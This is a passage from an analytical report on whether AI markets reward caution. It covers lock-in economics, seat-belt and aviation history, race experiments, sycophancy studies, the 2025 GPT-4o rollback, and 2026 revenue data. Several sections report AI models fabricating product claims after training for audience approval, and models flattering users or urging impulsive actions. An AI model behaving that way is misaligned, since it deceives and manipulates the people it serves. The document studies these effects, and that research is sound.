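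The outcome is this uncertain only because buyers are evenly divided. If 55 percent of them preferred A, it would win more than 98 percent of the time. In the ten-customer example, where a lead of three decides the winner, the same majority would give A only a 65 percent chance. Chance therefore matters most when each adopter strongly influences the next. A larger share of buyers helps A more than stronger preferences among its supporters. If buyers are evenly split but A's supporters prefer it by 4 points instead of 2, A wins about 66 percent of the time in Puffert's version. A developer that sells caution would gain more from a small majority of mildly interested buyers than from a devoted half of the market.

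An early lead does not cause lock-in if a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites fill up. Customers then turn to whichever option is behind, and the market settles into a predictable split. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. But once one has taken over, a small subsidy for the other does not change anyone's choice, and a large enough one may drive out the winner.

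### Whether markets get stuck with the worse option

Arthur also constructed a case in which everyone picks the wrong technology. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption. Technology B's payoff starts at 4 but rises by 0.3. Every newcomer chooses A, although after 90 adoptions its payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31 after the same number.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices persist but doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior ones. Persistence may do no harm, or a choice may look wrong only in hindsight. They count persistence as a market failure only if a better arrangement was feasible and people had, or could have obtained, the information to choose it. They expect such failures to be rare, because anyone who spots one can profit by correcting it.

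In Arthur's example, B's owner could pay the first adopter slightly more than 6 to choose B, the next a little less, and so on. If A had no adopters yet and its owner didn't respond, subsidies totalling about 63 would bring in the first 20 adopters, after which B would need no more subsidies. Over 100 adoptions, B is worth about 390 more to its adopters than A, so B's owner could recover the 63 by charging later adopters more.

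Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical example is the home video recorder. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling a machine in the rival VHS format that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Sony's newest, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. The usual counterexample is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David thought it had won largely because typing schools taught it first. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's account of how QWERTY won.

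David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that lock-in means only a stable state, good or bad, that a market cannot leave without an outside shock. He thought his critics had defined harmful lock-in so that it could not occur. Under their definition, everyone would gain from moving even after paying every cost of the move, so rational people would have moved already. The definition also ignores the cost of escaping, which a different early choice might have avoided. Puffert adds that suppliers and buyers of new products seldom know which will turn out better, so a market can become locked in before anyone can profit from correcting it.

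Early laboratory evidence suggested that a head start does not lock a market into the worse platform. In sixty rounds of competition between two trading platforms, run by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, players never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a head start (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?*, 2009). In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), Heggedal and Helland reproduced that result with Norwegian students and then changed a single payoff. Each market had four players, two acting like buyers and two like sellers, and all four did best by meeting on the better platform. In one version, the change raised the payoff for a lone seller facing both buyers on the worse platform, or a lone buyer facing both sellers, from 13 points to 24. That situation cannot last, because the other seller or buyer would follow, but the better platform's share still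 fell from more than 80 percent to less than 30 percent.

The students were trying to gain a temporary monopoly, which an early AI release also offers. The experiment shows that a move away from a bad option can easily fail, although four students choosing between two platforms are very different from the software industry.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument has a more basic gap when applied to AI safety. Their remedy works only if someone can collect the gains from the better option, and no developer can charge outsiders for sparing them the risks of its AI. A market could therefore stay with an approach everyone knew was dangerous, even without an early lead to overcome.

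### Reactors, cars and aircraft

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors looked more likely to dominate. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, citing a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to factors outside the technology.

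The most important backer of light-water nuclear reactors was the US Navy, which adopted them for its submarines and paid for much of their early development. When electricity companies began to buy reactors, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Commercial buyers followed the experience that had built up. The Navy had chosen light water deliberately, but for reasons that had little to do with power stations, so its selection for civilian power was an accident of history.

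Many engineers have considered light water reactors inferior, but the claim is hard to test because no rival received comparable development. A later model by Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis describe, explains how rivals can be left undeveloped. Each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so buyers keep returning to the one they know, and a better one may never get enough trials for them to learn that it is better.

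Car makers had a different problem in that buyers misunderstood the risk. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US road-safety agency, describes a widespread belief in the 1950s that people were better off being thrown clear of a crash. In 1951, the insurer Liberty Mutual and a belt manufacturer had asked Cornell University to study how crashes injure people, and its researchers found that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury.

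Ford made safety a main theme of its 1956 advertising. The new cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that cushioned the driver, and buyers could add seat belts for about $9 a seat, according to Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*. General Motors tried to discourage the use of seat belts. Ford dropped the campaign within months, and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to The Henry Ford's museum record *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*.

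The sales figures don't support such a firm conclusion. Robert McNamara, the executive behind the campaign, announced that one in seven Ford buyers had ordered belts and 43 percent had ordered padding for the dashboard and sun visors. Ronan reports that demand for belts far exceeded the company's expectations, but Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* finds that Ford neither gained nor lost sales against Chevrolet. A good number of Ford buyers would pay for safety features, but apparently few chose a Ford because of them. Explanations for the retreat include pressure from General Motors, disappointing sales and the arrival of more exciting products to advertise. Carmakers that adopted the apparent lesson were behaving like the imitators Alchian describes and generalizing from a single case.

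Ronan thinks the retreat set car safety back by almost a decade and may have helped bring on regulation. The American Medical Association had already asked manufacturers in 1954 to consider fitting seat belts, and by late 1955 a delegate was proposing federal safety standards.

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and let competitors use the patent. It built a lasting reputation for safety but never became one of the largest car makers. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, and in 1984 New York became the first state to make people wear them. Insurers had helped pay for the evidence and some buyers had paid for the equipment, but belts spread to every manufacturer mainly because regulators required them.

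In aviation, fear of crashes threatened the whole industry, since a nervous passenger could take the train instead of looking for a safer airline. American aviation companies pressed for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, under which the federal government began to license pilots and certify aircraft. Curbside Classic dates the seat-belt requirement for civilian aircraft to the same year, about four decades before the requirement for cars. The armed forces, which were losing trained crews in crashes, paid for much of the later research into crash survival.

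An early lead did little to help an aircraft maker whose product failed. Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 because of metal fatigue, and the authorities grounded the rest. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, only weeks before Boeing's larger 707, which outsold it many times over. The 707's size and range also helped Boeing, but de Havilland had lost its lead during four years out of the market.

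In aviation, regulators did the selecting, supported by an industry that needed passengers' trust. Conditions were unusually favourable because a plane crash kills paying customers in public, and investigators can usually find the cause. If AI failures are slow, hard to trace or harmful mainly to people other than the customers, AI would be closer to the car industry of the 1950s.

### Feedback and switching costs in AI

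User data is the closest parallel in AI to Arthur's increasing returns. Choi and colleagues describe a loop in which users' prompts, corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. This data is most useful for specialised tasks and unusual requests, which developers struggle to anticipate. It may also become more valuable as high-quality training text grows scarce.

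But much of a model's ability comes from training on large collections of text, often public, before it has any customers. A new developer can therefore enter the market with a good product and no users. If the benefit of additional user data levels off, then by Arthur's reasoning several developers can share the market. Outsiders can't easily measure where the benefit levels off, because the developers hold the data.

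Switching costs differ greatly between customers. Choi and colleagues expect them to rise as personal AI agents learn people's habits and become part of their work. A user who switches would then lose the personalisation and have to train a new assistant, and connected applications may stop working.

A company that buys model access through a programming interface can switch developers much more easily. DeepSeek and several other developers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer may need to change little more than the web address, access key and model name. Some businesses routinely send different requests to different developers' models. Switching still takes work, because instructions tuned for one model may do badly on another, and a buyer such as a bank will want to repeat its tests. Buyers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

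In Arthur's model, customers choose once and never reconsider, but a business that pays by the request can reconsider every month, and the leading developer among business buyers has already changed. So far, it looks hard to lock customers in through the programming interface. Lock-in is more plausible with personal agents, and a delayed release could hurt a developer more there.

Long contracts for computing power lock in developers more than customers. A developer with a multi-year data-centre contract must pay whether or not its newest model is on sale, so each month of extra testing becomes more expensive. The contract gives customers no reason to stay, and the same chips can usually run a cautious developer's models just as well as a hasty one's.

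AI-assisted research is the feedback loop that could do most to make a lead permanent. Choi and colleagues, drawing on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, note that a laboratory with better internal models can build the next generation faster, and so extend its lead. Google reported in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading developers. If each generation speeds up the next by more than rivals can copy, a lead of a few months could widen without limit. If rivals can quickly reproduce each advance, or if experiments and chips limit progress more than programming does, the lead should stay small.

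Withholding a model from the public would set a developer back less in this loop than in the user-data loop. A developer has to release a model to learn from customers, but it could use an unreleased model in its own research and still gain most of the research advantage. An alignment-first developer would give up that advantage only if it also restricted the model's use inside the company, where a misaligned system could do harm too.

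A secure lead might leave more room for safety. In Armstrong and his co-authors' race model, the leader can be cautious in proportion to its lead. The pressure to release is greatest earlier, while the market is still open and firms expect it to close. That expectation can start a race even if it is wrong. Until VHS reached the United States in the summer of 1977, Betamax's two years alone in the market would have seemed a strong reason to release early.

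An industry can also become locked in to a method even as its leading firms change. The leading AI developers build their models in broadly similar ways, and each new model adds to the tools and experience that make those methods attractive. Safety researchers study the same designs because those are the ones in use. A developer that wanted to use a different design, perhaps one whose behaviour was easier to verify, would face the same difficulty as a company selling gas-cooled reactors to utilities already experienced with light-water ones.

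## Experiments with people and with AI models

Researchers can't rerun the history of nuclear power with a different first customer, but they can repeat an experiment and change only one condition. However, the participants are usually volunteers playing for a few pounds, or AI models standing in for customers. Researchers have used such experiments to study firms' practices and models' traits. None of the experiments below has customers choose between a cautious company and a hasty one, so they provide little evidence about which firms would grow.

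### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers were paired online and each asked to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They then saw each other's choices and positions. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

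Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each round also paid 1 point each if both players chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 to the Unsafe player and 0.6 to the Safe one. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

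The table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds (the average length of a race) if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

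When the maximum risk is 10 percent, always playing Unsafe earns more points than always playing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the rival. But a player who can mix the two can beat a rival who always plays Safe by half a step with one Unsafe choice in nine rounds. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, that choice carries a risk of under 7 percent and raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 103.

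Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how that person played. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group.

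The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results had led them to revise their theory. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference that is barely statistically significant. However, 69 percent of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. The difference is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

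With the registered predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han examined how each choice depended on what had just happened in the race, using data from 338 participants in 172 pairs. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, e^0.607 ≈ 1.8). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50 to about 65 percent.

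Players who fell behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe, but only in some situations. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, this pattern disappeared, and leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose it again. The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

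These findings are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because anyone can search finished data until a pattern turns up. If someone checks 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone will produce at least one apparent discovery 64 percent of the time. The effect of the opponent's choice is too strong to dismiss easily as luck, but it shrinks to about 1.3 times and narrowly misses statistical significance in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. This type of analysis allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others. The researchers also caution against treating the effect as causal, since both players' choices depend on their shared history. A programmed opponent whose moves they controlled would give a cleaner test.

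### An evolutionary model of the race

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last choice. Conditionally Antisocial Safe also copies, but starts with Unsafe. As in Han and colleagues' earlier race model, profitable strategies spread by imitation. In a simulated population of 100, a player using strategy B who compares earnings with a player using strategy A switches to A with probability

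1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are the strategies' expected earnings and β is the strength of selection. Players also sometimes switch to a random strategy, which keeps all four in circulation.

When selection is strong (β = 2), Always Unsafe dominates if the maximum risk is below about 20 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe between 20 and 60 percent, and Conditionally Safe above that. Always Safe does badly throughout, because a rival that plays Unsafe once and then copies its moves beats it by half a step. Conditionally Safe does well at high risk because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival, loses the race, and so never faces the setback. This protection is peculiar to the game, since a company that came second to a careless AI developer would still be exposed to a catastrophe.

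The model fits the participants best when selection is extremely weak (β = 0.01) and 5 percent of strategy changes are random. At that setting, a player comparing strategies adopts one that earns 50 points more only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if earnings made no difference. Under strong selection, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent, yet the participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also picked the four strategies after seeing how people played, and had results from only three groups to match. The fit is therefore weak evidence that people followed these strategies, and even weaker evidence that profit would spread those strategies through an industry.

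The experiment bears on the selection of practices. If companies behave like these players, one developer's decision to shorten its testing would lead rivals to shorten theirs, even if none of them liked taking risks. The game leaves out much of what might prevent or encourage this. It has no customers, and an Unsafe choice can hurt only the winner who made it, so the hazard externality is missing. Players see each other's choices immediately, whereas developers often keep their testing private. The prize is about 50 times what a player earns in a typical round, so the game resembles a contest with one decisive winner more than an industry in which several firms earn revenue for years. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one.

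### Training models to win customers

Competition could also change the models themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training a language model to beat a competitor affects the model's honesty. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

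The model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different invented biographies, who each explained what they thought of both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards, the trained model competed against the original model on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

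The table gives the results of the second method. A model that had gained nothing from training would win 50 percent of its contests.

| Job and fault | Model | Contests won after training | Faulty messages before | Faulty messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
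| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one faulty example, the trained model's pitch for a watch case included praise for its soft silicone, which appeared nowhere in the product description. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material.

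Deception usually rose, but most of the increases were small. The paper's summary reports a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but these figures come from different training methods. Under one method, the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose 14 percent, from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or about three more pitches in every thousand. The sales figure refers to Llama's win rate under the other method, which was 6.3 percentage points above 50 percent, while misrepresentation rose by only 6 percent. The largest increase in deception, a near tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media, comes from a single model and method.

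Deception can't explain much of the commercial gain either. Three extra misleading pitches in a thousand could not have produced a six-point advantage, even if all three had won. Llama's sales pitches must have improved mostly in other ways and become slightly more dishonest as a by-product. A trait can spread even if it isn't what wins the sale, so a developer can't rely on buyers' indifference to lies to keep them out of its products.

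The side effects of competing for an audience depend on who is in it. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple demographic profiles, misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose, by averages of 18 and 19 percent. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. That is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness seems real. But these people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the watch case, so they couldn't discover that it wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might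 reduce the dishonesty.

This experiment concerns model traits. Its competitors are sellers, candidates and people seeking attention, each using an AI model to write for them. AI developers instead compete through repeated sales of a product that customers use every day. The experiment most closely resembles AI development in how the models are trained, since developers also adjust their models according to which answers people like.

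### Whether users prefer flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to agree with users, flatter them or validate their actions, even when disagreement would serve them better. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models on posts about personal disputes in which users of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

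They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were about 13 percent more inclined to return to it.

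Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users like these would not reject a product for flattering them, because they don't know that it does. In this respect, AI advice is a credence good. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

They compared only approval with disapproval, however, and each person saw only one kind of reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to a market choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their five studies, 500 people talked briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of the same model, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. They then picked the version they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6 percent of the time,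 compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

The sycophantic version kept its appeal in a longer study, which divided 1,364 people among the three versions and a group without AI. Over three weeks, its users consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and felt increasingly understood. They also became slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 5.7. A developer that judged its product by how users felt after each session would have missed this decline. Still, 45 percent of the people given a choice had preferred a neutral or challenging model, which may be enough to support a less flattering product.

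The interpretation of these results depends on how much models already flatter users. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be extremely sycophantic. When a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the extremely sycophantic version 9 percent. Yet among 200 people who each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, the accuracy-first version received the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary version.

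In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Some people decided alone, some consulted an ordinary chatbot, and some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again, a choice that could determine which chatbot they got later.

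Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 102 other models from 17 companies the same opening questions. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that "market forces are not pushing toward greater sycophancy", and suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

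Most of these results would fit together if the market had already pushed models to the level of flattery users prefer. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, so their experiment in effect tested less flattery than usual, and people disliked it. Naveed and Fain, and Conlon and Schwardmann, also tested more flattery than usual, and it won no extra approval. That is what one would expect if models were already at the preferred level, so it is not evidence that competition is harmless. A developer would then face an alignment tax, in the form of lower ratings, for making its model franker than its rivals', and would gain nothing by making it more flattering.

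The tax could be smaller than it looks. Naveed and Fain did not separate disagreement from tone, so their accurate version may have scored lower because it sounded cold. If so, a developer could reduce the tax by teaching its model to disagree more warmly. The type of task probably matters too, since people with money at stake have more reason to want an honest adviser than people describing a quarrel.

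Ordinary sycophancy can be less harmful than Cheng and colleagues' results suggest. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning before they consulted a chatbot. Although the chatbot favoured arguments for the user's side, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the opposite. The chatbot apparently supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

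All four studies provide evidence about model traits, and they resemble the market more closely than the race game does because participants talked to real models of the kind that companies sell. But nobody paid for the product or had to give up a more capable model to get a franker one. Most conversations were short, and most participants were American volunteers paid by the researchers.

### The GPT-4o update

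OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models then behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them against several reward signals, and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

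Users' approval counted again when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It launched the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

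OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had led OpenAI to change the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

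A fast-deployment developer could point out that wide release exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and that the company fixed it within days. An alignment-first developer could reply that the company's own experts had given a warning before the release, and that a short delay to investigate would have spared users the fault. OpenAI has since moved towards the second view in its stated policy, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when tests with users look good.

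The episode is evidence about both traits and practices, and it has the advantage of coming from the actual market. It is less informative about what customers wanted. The update also changed the model's memory and added more recent data, so the test group may have liked it for reasons other than flattery. OpenAI gave no figures for how strongly they preferred it, and did not report any cancelled subscriptions after the full release. Withdrawing the update may have prevented a loss of customers, or it may have lost the company some approval that it could otherwise have kept.

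## Sales figures and what buyers say they choose on

Anthropic has the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*, and its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. Sales figures don't show whether customers chose Anthropic for its caution, because a company that buys Claude gets Anthropic's coding ability, prices and safety policies together.

### The sales record

OpenAI earned far more revenue than Anthropic in 2025. It booked $13.1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes that figure from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that 董 (2026) relays in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how quickly the order changed.

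| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

The second-quarter totals come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), and the first-quarter totals follow from those and each company's growth between the two quarters. For the third quarter, Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) takes Anthropic's figure from its share-offering prospectus, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report on OpenAI.

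OpenAI still has a much larger consumer business than Anthropic. It has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers bring in about half its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), another Chinese report relaying Bloomberg. Many more people use ChatGPT without paying. Anthropic has about 40 million smaller customers, who account for 26 percent of its revenue, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

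Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, points out that Google bundles much of its business AI into its Workspace and Cloud products, so it doesn't show up as separate AI sales. He thinks Google is also cutting into ChatGPT's consumer lead, helped by its search engine and its position in smartphones. He gives no sales figures for xAI's Grok but counts it among the models that lack market clout.

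### How the revenue figures are made

Many of the largest numbers in news reports are run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. The year-end rate is almost twice the $4.6 billion that Anthropic booked over the whole year, but the two figures are consistent. If the run rate had climbed in a straight line, it would have averaged $5 billion, close to the booked revenue.

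Run rates can also hide a pause in growth. Anthropic's was $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and $65 billion by the end of July, according to You and Bye. In November, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reported a rate of $81 billion and described a one-month surge. But the $17 billion Anthropic booked in the third quarter works out at $68 billion a year, barely above the July rate, so its sales apparently grew little in August and September.

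Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through partners differently, which makes their revenue harder to compare. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, since the right one depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer.

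OpenAI's revenue is much higher when counted by Anthropic's method. In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, which was an attempt to restate it by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a direct comparison. By OpenAI's own method it was $50 billion. If the same 40 percent adjustment held all year, OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis would have been about $8.0 billion in the first quarter, $9.4 billion in the second and $14 billion in the third. Anthropic would still have moved ahead in the second quarter, but its third-quarter lead would shrink from 70 percent to about 21 percent. These estimates are rough, because investors who tried to convert the figures decided they didn't have enough information to do it accurately.

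### Who leads among business customers

According to a widely repeated figure, Anthropic has 55 percent of the business market. The figure comes from *2026* (2026), the annual report on corporate AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It measures business spending on access to models through a programming interface (API), and leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and AI that Google sells as part of other products. The table shows the firm's estimates over time, in percent. They are not fully comparable, because some of the earlier ones describe usage rather than spending.

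| Developer | End of 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 34 | 25 | 27 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 55 |
| Google | – | – | 20 | 21 | 9 |

The software developer Willison (2024) quotes a passage containing the 2023 and 2024 figures, and the mid-2025 figures are from National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025).

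Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its report appears beneath a banner congratulating the company on its share offering. The firm gains if customers and investors see Anthropic as the leader, though that doesn't make its estimate wrong. The sample is also a weakness because AI spending is very concentrated. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for the report in September 2026. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so the result could be very different depending on whether the survey reached a few of the biggest spenders.

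Other surveys put different developers in the lead. The venture firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, estimated OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56 percent in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which predates most of Anthropic's growth in 2026. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked companies which platform they mainly use to build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) asked companies which developers' AI they were running in production. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reports card-spending data on more than 70,000 American organisations from Ramp, an expense-management company.

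| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on API access, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | Menlo Ventures |
| Share of Ramp's paying customers, July 2026 | 44% | 40% | – | Kitson |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% | Marshall |
| In use in production, September 2026 | – | 41% | 68% | VentureBeat |

The Google figure covers anyone using Google Cloud or Gemini, which probably explains why it is so high. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology companies and don't include large corporations that use other expense systems. If Ramp's percentages are shares of all its customers, at least 28 percent of them were paying both Anthropic and OpenAI in July, since only 56 percent were paying for AI at all. A company can easily keep both suppliers, which fits the weak lock-in among business buyers.

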